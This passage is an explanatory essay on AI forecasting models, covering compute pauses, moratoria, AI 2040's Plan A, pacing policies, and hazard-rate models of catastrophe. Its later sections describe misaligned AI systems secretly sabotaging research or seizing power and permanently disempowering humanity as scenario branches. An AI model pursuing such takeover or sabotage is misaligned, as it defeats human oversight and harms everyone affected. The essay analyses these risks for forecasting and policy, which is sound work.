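The value of 5 is invented, and the right value would be hard to measure. The cost might barely change if a company that loses a planning fight in one county builds in the next. Astral Codex Ten gives an outright datacentre ban as an example of the kind of thing politicians propose. Modelling a ban would require a hard limit instead of a higher price.

Two features of GATE can keep a simulated shock from working as intended. First, a cap on physical computing power doesn't stop effective compute from growing, because algorithms keep improving. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every 16 months, a training run of the same permitted size has eight times the effective compute after four years. Second, GATE's planner solves for all years at once, so a moratorium entered for 2030 would presumably change investment from the first year of the simulation.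 To make the moratorium a surprise, a user has to run the model without it up to 2029, then start a new simulation from there with the moratorium included.

### A twelve-month halt to training

The *AI Compute Growth Simulator*, an interactive page based on Epoch AI's data, has the world's AI computing capacity doubling about every seven months. If governments stop all training for a year but chip factories keep working, the stock of chips at the end of the halt is

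$$2^{12/7} \approx 3.3$$

times what it was at the start. Developers can use all of it on the first day after the halt.

How much the halt delays AI depends on what else stops. This table also assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that companies can still replace worn-out chips during a halt to chip production.

| What stops besides training | Effective compute when the halt ends (start = 1) | Delay compared with no halt |
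|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | None |
| Algorithm research | 3.3 | 6 months |
| Growth in the chip stock | 3 | 6 months |
| Both | 1 | 12 months |

In the first row, developers return to the old trend with their first big training run, so the public sees little change for a year and then one large jump in ability instead of several small ones. That row underestimates how much a halt would slow progress, because algorithm research needs experiments, many of which involve training. The last row also underestimates the slowdown if factories close completely. At GATE's default rate of wear, 30 percent of the chips would be gone after a year, and restarting the factories would take time.

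The extra chips would also speed up a takeoff after the pause. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. A 3.3-fold increase would make it 2.3 times as fast, shortening a one-year takeoff to about five months. A writer who pauses a run and resumes the original curve a year later is assuming the conditions in the last row of the table, probably without meaning to.

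### Slower growth instead of a halt

Governments might slow the growth of computing power without stopping it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to METR's time horizons. (Joel Becker works at METR.) In their model compute matters twice. Larger training runs lengthen the horizon directly, and experiments, which also need compute, improve the algorithms. Since time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that

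$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

If compute grows at half its old rate, so does the time horizon.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms were the same and only the training compute varied. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. The line levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

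They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it would have without the slowdown. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and a milestone due four years later would slip by four.

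These estimated delays are probably too long now. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits research on algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. METR has since found signs that AI labour is speeding up research at Anthropic. If that continues, progress could stay fast while chip supplies grow slowly, and a chip tax would delay progress much less than the formula implies.

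The slowdown in their example also has no political cause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow even without regulation, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before committing more. If a law limits growth to a rate the industry was about to slow to anyway, it doesn't change the results of the model run, though it may still matter to the scenario's story.

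### Ten more years in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the fullest attempt to write a story around a slowdown. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario Astral Codex Ten describes, the US proposes joint regulation of AI after several alarming incidents. China has its own fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace at least 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to datacentres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they hold the limit at the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

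Much of the story's reasoning comes from supplements on takeoff, compute, capability scaling and the possible decline of the deal. The story combines their estimates with choices that could not have come from a model.

| Part of the story | Basis |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal | One timeline, chosen from an uncertain forecast |
| The US proposes joint regulation | Assumed, since the US makes only good decisions in the story |
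| China accepts | A judgement about China's interests |
| The chip stock grows fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then much more slowly | A projection that depends on the deal |
| Ten times the compute makes takeoff five times as fast | The group's estimate |
| AI stays at top human level from the mid-2030s | A policy the group recommends |
| The deal survives until 2040 | Chosen, although the group's estimate is about even odds |
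| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Chosen for the flow of the story |

The last row shows that the date in the title is less of a forecast than it looks. Astral Codex Ten says that if the AI systems of 2040 wanted until 2100 to be sure of their plans, people should give them that time.

The scenario deliberately limits algorithmic progress while more chips are built, extending the second row of the pause table over a decade. One reason, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, is that inspectors can count and guard chips, whereas algorithms leak. Another is that plentiful chips let developers choose safer methods that use computing power less efficiently, such as systems that reason in readable words.

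The cost is a dangerous stockpile, which both sides of the debate call dry tinder. Forethought quotes the compute supplement's growth rates, which add up to a hundredfold increase by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On the group's rule of thumb, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last

$$\frac{365}{5^2} \approx 15 \text{ days in 2033, and } \frac{365}{5^4} \approx 0.6 \text{ days in 2040}$$

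The second figure is hard to take literally, because developers need time to train and test each new system, but even 15 days would be too short for most governments to act.

This matters because the deal may well fail. The co-author reports the estimate from the *Deal Decline* supplement as about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly hazard rate is

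$$1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%$$

and the chance of trouble within the first three years is about 19 percent. A writer who wants to represent the estimate fairly would need a second story, with a breakdown in, say, 2034.

*AI 2040* proposes to deal with the stockpile by making each side able to destroy the other's new datacentres. New American datacentres go to Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones go to Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would actually destroy them. By 2040 the US has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each also keeps a protected reserve at home, in proportion to what it had before the deal, and the American reserve is ten times the size of China's. If the US cheated and China responded as agreed, China would lose most of its economy's new capacity and end up further behind. Forethought's objection is strong, and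 China's decision would make a very good scene in a scenario.

Forethought leans towards the opposite policy at first, with a ban on new chip factories and slow progress through better algorithms. People can add chips later if that goes badly, but they are unlikely to agree to destroy chips they already have. However, better algorithms would leak to secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate of about 0.5 percent for the share of world compute that a competent secret Chinese project could divert. It also gives a risk of around 20 percent that a secret project would overtake the deal's members or come close enough to force them to act.

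A breakthrough that needed far less compute than the leading systems would threaten both policies. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points to the takeoff supplement for the model of AI progress and argues that such breakthroughs have been rare. That is a sensible starting assumption, but enforcement depends heavily on it because the inspectors monitor chips.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a story can't test a policy if it stipulates the political change the policy needs. He notes that the individual authors gave Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance. A reader of the launch post made the related point that the story never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, which voters who dislike those companies might prefer to a treaty. Friedman is right about the first step of the story, but the later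 steps do test the policy, because writing them out exposed the stockpile problem and forced the group to find an answer.

### Pacing one country

In August 2026 the group turned to what the US could do alone. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four tentative options:

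- Stop all improvement of the most advanced models for a time, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- Require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish.
- Let companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- Set a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors estimate for each company.

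The group ran the second and third options through the AI Futures Model. For the second, it assumed that the remaining 5 percent of compute goes to making AI more capable, and that the published safety research helps as much as another 5 percent would.

As a rough calculation, suppose a company cuts the share of its compute used to develop better AI from 60 percent to 10 percent. If labour and compute matter equally to research, as in Cotra's example, research slows to about 41 percent of its former speed. Training runs also shrink to a sixth of their former size. But if the percentage stays fixed and the company's compute still grows 3.3-fold a year, training runs regain their old size in about 18 months and keep growing at the same rate as before.

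The age limit hardly affects a slow takeoff but greatly slows a fast one, which makes it attractive to people who disagree about how fast takeoff will be. If AI's contribution to research doubles every 18 months, a nine-month-old system still provides 71 percent of what the newest one would, compared with an eighth if the contribution doubles every three months. In the group's modelling, the limit allows faster progress than the compute shares do at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where extra time is worth more.

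Competition from China limits how long the US could slow or pause AI development alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies get much of their progress by learning from American models and algorithms. A scenario in which the US pauses alone for three years and stays ahead contradicts that estimate. A pause under an international agreement might last for years or decades.

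### Backlash inside the loop

The main weakness of a shock at a fixed date is that it ignores what causes real backlash. People demand a halt when they lose jobs, when an AI system causes an accident, or when the economy changes faster than they can stand. A moratorium that starts in January 2030 in every run starts even in runs where none of these things has happened.

The alternative is to make the moratorium endogenous. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a national moratorium is 2 percent, plus four percentage points for every point by which unemployment exceeds its level without AI. This rule gives the following results for the Anthropic Institute's 2030 scenarios.

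| Scenario | Unemployment | Chance of a moratorium that year |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3.9% | 2% |
| Substantial | 4.6% | 5% |
| Extreme | 11.9% | 34% |

When the models include backlash, it stops the fastest-growth runs more often than the slow ones. A forecaster who ignores it will give too much weight to the later years of the extreme scenario, which many runs would never reach. But if a moratorium protects jobs, voters may lose interest and let it lapse, and developers then restart with several times as many chips. A scenario with this feedback would alternate between pauses and rapid advances instead of having a single ban.

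Under the same equation, a backlash that depends on unemployment would come too late to matter in a software-driven takeoff, because most people would still have their jobs while it happened. Anger would have to come from something else, perhaps an accident or a leak from inside a company.

Some pieces of such a model already exist. In Davidson's model, investors react when AI passes a threshold, but voters never do. The pacing proposal includes a rule that would be easy to program, in which the government measures AI's capabilities and adjusts the required compute shares if progress is too fast. Once adopted, the rule would make policy respond to events within a run, although the decision to adopt it would still come from outside the model.

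Modellers have a good reason to leave political responses as user inputs. A user who types in "moratorium, 2030" makes an assumption that anyone can see and change. The invented equation's four points per point of unemployment is a much less obvious assumption, because it rests on a theory of how democracies react to layoffs. Political forecasts have also proved unreliable. On Lawfare's podcast about *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

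A conditional shock keeps most of the advantages of both. For example, the writer states that a moratorium begins six months after unemployment passes 7 percent, and applies this rule to every run. Readers can see the rule and dispute the threshold. In the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario, unemployment doesn't reach that level before 2030, so no moratorium occurs. In the "extreme" scenario it does, and the writer can describe the hearings, strikes and lobbying during the six months before the moratorium begins.

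## 2023–2026: adding alignment failure and catastrophe to the models

The models that leave out parliaments also leave out alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and does serious harm. Modelers can add it with one extra equation, but they have to guess its parameter values.

### What the models assume about AI's behaviour

Davidson wrote that the Full Takeoff Model can predict when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, but that it "cannot predict" outcomes such as "AI kills us all if it's not aligned". He also thought that AI able to do every cognitive task could very likely permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. His estimates of takeoff length don't account for an unusually large effort to slow down because of that danger.

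He returned to alignment when he interpreted the results. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he says his forecast of slow adoption applies only if AI does what people intend. Otherwise, AI could affect the world very suddenly, when misaligned systems first realise that together they can take power. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI out of nearly the whole economy until a misaligned system seizes control, so the growth column of a run would give no warning.

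According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE counts a digital worker on an automated task as exactly equal to a person when it adds up labour. The model therefore assumes, in effect, that every digital worker does its job.

The AI Futures Project describes its model's main output as the path of AI's ability to automate and speed up AI research. The milestones, up to superintelligence, are levels of skill, so a system that reached one while secretly working against its developers would still count. Sabotage would presumably slow research, but in the model's equations more AI labour means more progress.

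These omissions follow from how the models work. The production functions in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* have no inputs that depend on who is in control. If AI systems took over all factories and ran them for their own purposes, gross world product could follow the same curve. GATE does track household consumption, but its only decision-maker is a planner whose objective is household consumption. To represent a loss of control, modellers would have to add a second decision-maker with different goals.

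A model run therefore doesn't determine how the scenario ends. *AI 2027* added its own assumptions about whether its AI would be misaligned and what the AI would want. One writer could end the same run with abundance for everyone and another with human extinction, and both endings would fit the model's numbers up to that point.

### A hazard rate

The simplest repair is a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next month if it hasn't happened yet. With a hazard of 2 percent a month, the chance of a catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff is

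$$1 - 0.98^{18} \approx 30\%$$

If takeoff lasts 36 months, the chance is 52 percent. On these assumptions, slowing down is a mistake, because it only prolongs the danger.

The result depends on what causes the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two sources, using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a system of a given ability in use, so it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes.

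This table compares the two, with and without safety research that removes 5 percent of the remaining hazard each month. The comparison assumes that progress is steady and that every level of ability is equally dangerous.

| Source of the hazard | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each month | 30% | 52% |
| Each gain in ability | 30% | 30% |
| Each month, with safety research | 22% | 29% |
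| Each gain in ability, with safety research | 22% | 16% |

If the hazard is tied to gains in ability, slowing down does no harm, but it helps only if people use the time to make later steps safer. Even safety research isn't always enough, because the extra months add exposure (third row). Under state hazard, a delay helps only if later systems are more dangerous than the one people have while they wait.

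### Gan's takeoff model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines both kinds of hazard in a model of one AI company. It begins with the Automated Coder and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 between these milestones at the speed

$$v = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{x\,Q}$$

$Q$ is the company's computing power, which doubles every six months whatever the company does, and $x$ is the share that goes into capability research. $\phi(F)$ is how productive research is with AI of ability $F$, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. At full speed, half of the computing power goes into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest to customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, during which computing power grows eightfold, so research ends up $10 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 28$ times as fast as it began.

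The monthly hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,v\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. The company covers the second half of the ability scale in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months.

Gan took the length of takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Both are judgements, as Gan says. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys, so Gan worked backwards from another of the group's judgements, that strict limits on each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan represented those limits as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and calculated that each month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3 percent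 of all later hazard. After 12 months, about 36 percent of it is left:

$$0.356 \times 1.386 + 0.018 \approx 0.511, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.511} \approx 40\%$$

Here 1.386 is the total hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 0.018 is the hazard during the pause. The finding that an early pause makes AI much safer is therefore an assumption Gan put into the model.

The model is more informative about timing. At the start of takeoff, waiting a month adds about 0.002 to the total hazard and removes more than 0.1 from the hazard still ahead. At the end, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so waiting a month would bring a more than 40 percent chance of catastrophe, with almost no dangerous steps left to make safer. This result assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does.

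Gan also asks whether a government could promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. To meet the ceiling, safety research must cut the state hazard of the final system by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

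A policy of spending a year on safety research alone and then following the original path a year late can keep them, even if productivity is 31 percent lower than assumed. By then the company has four times as many chips, so its old pace requires an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The extra chips therefore reduce the risk, provided that someone stops the company from using them to go faster. With this policy, the chance of catastrophe at the lower productivity is 8 percent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to see how a company would survive that.

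### Pauses with a rival

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country, which is six months behind and learns much of what it knows from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. (A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), uses the same takeoff model.)

The chance of a catastrophe anywhere depends on the policy, but also on what happens after one country finishes.

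| Policy | The first to finish ends the danger | Both takeoffs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |
| The leader puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| The leader's research uses only older AI | 87% | 97% |
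| The leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

For a two-year joint pause, the choice of column matters more than anything the two countries do during the pause. The left-hand column assumes that the winner somehow makes the other country's AI safe, perhaps by using its own AI for defence. A writer has to decide deliberately whether the scenario ends that way.

Compared with an open race, the last two policies make the leader's AI safer but the world more dangerous. They slow the leader down late in takeoff, when its systems are already very capable. The follower then catches up, and the world has two dangerous projects at once.

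Joint pauses also get harder to sustain over time. Both countries' chips keep multiplying, so a follower that cheats 12 months into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that cheats 24 months in would catch up in 5.7. The less time there is to respond, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating, and eventually inspection costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. Checking that both sides do equally good safety research makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the 19 months to about 25.

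The direction of this result is more convincing than the dates. Gan invented the countries' payoffs and assumed a risk of 10 percent if they cooperate and 40 percent if they race. The takeoff simulation gives about 2 and 80 percent. With the simulation's figures, an agreement is possible only between months 6 and 10 of a pause. Before month 6, racing is so deadly that the leader wouldn't restart its own programme to punish cheating, and the follower knows this.

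### How much risk is growth worth?

As Gan notes, the economist Charles Jones has studied how much existential risk people should accept in return for growth from AI, and how much they should spend to reduce it. Adding a hazard rate to GATE wouldn't be enough to answer these questions. In its planner's formula, a household that consumes one unit gets a utility of zero, the same as if it didn't exist. This is harmless when survival is certain, because adding a constant to every year's utility doesn't change the best plan, but the constant matters a great deal once extinction is possible.

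A version with the constant is

$$u(c) = b + \frac{c^{\,1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta}$$

where $c$ is consumption compared with today and $b$ is the value of being alive at today's consumption. As before, $\eta$ determines how quickly extra money loses its value. The largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking is then

$$p = 1 - \frac{u(1)}{u(c)}$$

Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, so that $b = 6$.

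| $\eta$ | Risk worth taking for ten times the consumption | Risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 28% | Almost any |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 19% | 27% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

When $\eta$ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At a value of 2 or 3, a tenfold increase in income brings utility close to that ceiling, so growth beyond that justifies little additional risk. Two people who agree on the growth rate and the hazard can therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead, if they assume different values of $\eta$.

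The table compares AI now with no AI ever, but the real choice may be between AI now and AI later. For someone with 40 years to live and an $\eta$ of 2, becoming ten times richer at once is worth $40 \times 6.9 = 276$, and getting there after a safe ten-year wait is worth $10 \times 6 + 30 \times 6.9 = 267$. This person should accept a risk of only about 3 percent to avoid the wait. People who also care about future generations should accept less, since those generations lose nothing from the wait.

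Longer lives, by contrast, would justify taking more risk. If AI also doubled this person's remaining years, accepting a risk of up to 57 percent would be better than never having AI. An ill character and one with young grandchildren could vote on opposite sides and both be reasoning correctly.

### Joining a risk model to a run

A scenario writer can take dates and levels of AI ability from a growth model, and branches with their probabilities from a risk model. Combining the two requires a common variable, such as the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, which Davidson uses in his shorter post. He expected AI to be able to do more than 60 percent of these tasks, and probably more than 85 percent, before it could disempower humanity.

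In the invented run at the beginning, AI does 50 percent of tasks in 2031 and 70 percent in 2033. If these are cognitive tasks and the pace stays the same, AI passes 60 percent in 2032 and 85 percent in mid-2034, so the dangerous branches belong between those dates.

A scenario writer can take the probabilities from Carlsmith's chain of premises. The first two, that developers can build the relevant systems and have reason to, are more or less settled in a world where AI does 60 percent of the work. Each of the next three gives the writer a different ending.

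| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster on that scale | $1 - 0.40 \times 0.65$ | 74% |
| AI does a trillion dollars of damage and people recover | $0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.60$ | 16% |
| People lose control for good | $0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40$ | 10% |

The last of these is a hazard of about 0.4 percent a month if spread evenly over the 30 months. When a branch ends in a loss of control, the writer should discard the remaining rows of the run, because people's decisions no longer explain the investment figures in those rows.

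Combining Carlsmith's estimates with a model run can lead a writer to count the same factor twice. Carlsmith's overall figure of 5 percent includes the probability of the first two premises, which the run has already met, so using that figure understates the risk by half. Adding a separate hazard of 2 percent a month for the same loss of control overstates the risk. Carlsmith's estimate for a permanent loss of control also allows for the world's response to an accident, so that response counts twice if the run already contains a moratorium triggered by accidents.

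Carlsmith's probabilities average over fast and slow takeoffs, but each model run has only one takeoff speed. According to the MTAIR map, very fast progress leaves less time to find and repair faults, so a fast run should get a higher probability of alignment failure than a slow one, though nobody knows how much higher.

The joined model also changes what a growth forecast means. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and catastrophe ends half of the worlds with fast takeoffs and a tenth of those with slow ones, then 64 percent of the surviving worlds had a slow takeoff. Even if AI is no safer, an average growth rate for 2040 that includes only surviving worlds will therefore be lower than the initial forecast, which included them all.

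The largest weakness is the hazard, which the main scenario sets at 75 percent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, so a writer can't swap one for another, but it is worth trying several values to see which conclusions hold. Some of Gan's do, such as the minimum productivity of safety research, which stays the same at 25, 10 or 5 percent as long as the ceiling on risk falls in proportion. But the agreement between countries collapses almost at once at the standard cost of inspection if the risk at full speed is 25 percent and the payoffs use the simulation's own risks.

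### The case for leaving catastrophe out

There are good reasons to keep these guesses out of a growth model. Modellers can check their assumptions about chip prices and investment against data every year, but they can't check an estimated chance of extinction that way. If both go into one calculation, the estimate with the least evidence may determine the result.

A separate risk model also lets people who disagree about the danger use the same GATE run. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and someone who thinks it is nearly hopeless can agree on when AI will be able to do 60 percent of tasks, then add their own risk branches. If the hazard were inside GATE, its planner would invest less in AI whenever the assumed danger was high, so the two would need separate runs, and even the number of chips would differ between them.

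This defence works for a model that describes what happens if AI does as people intend, provided its makers state that assumption. It fails when someone uses the model to decide how fast to develop AI. In a growth model without catastrophe, every month of delay is a loss, so the model can't show that slowing down is worthwhile. Sytsma's estimate of what would be lost by giving up Agent World, where AI is already safe, has this limitation.
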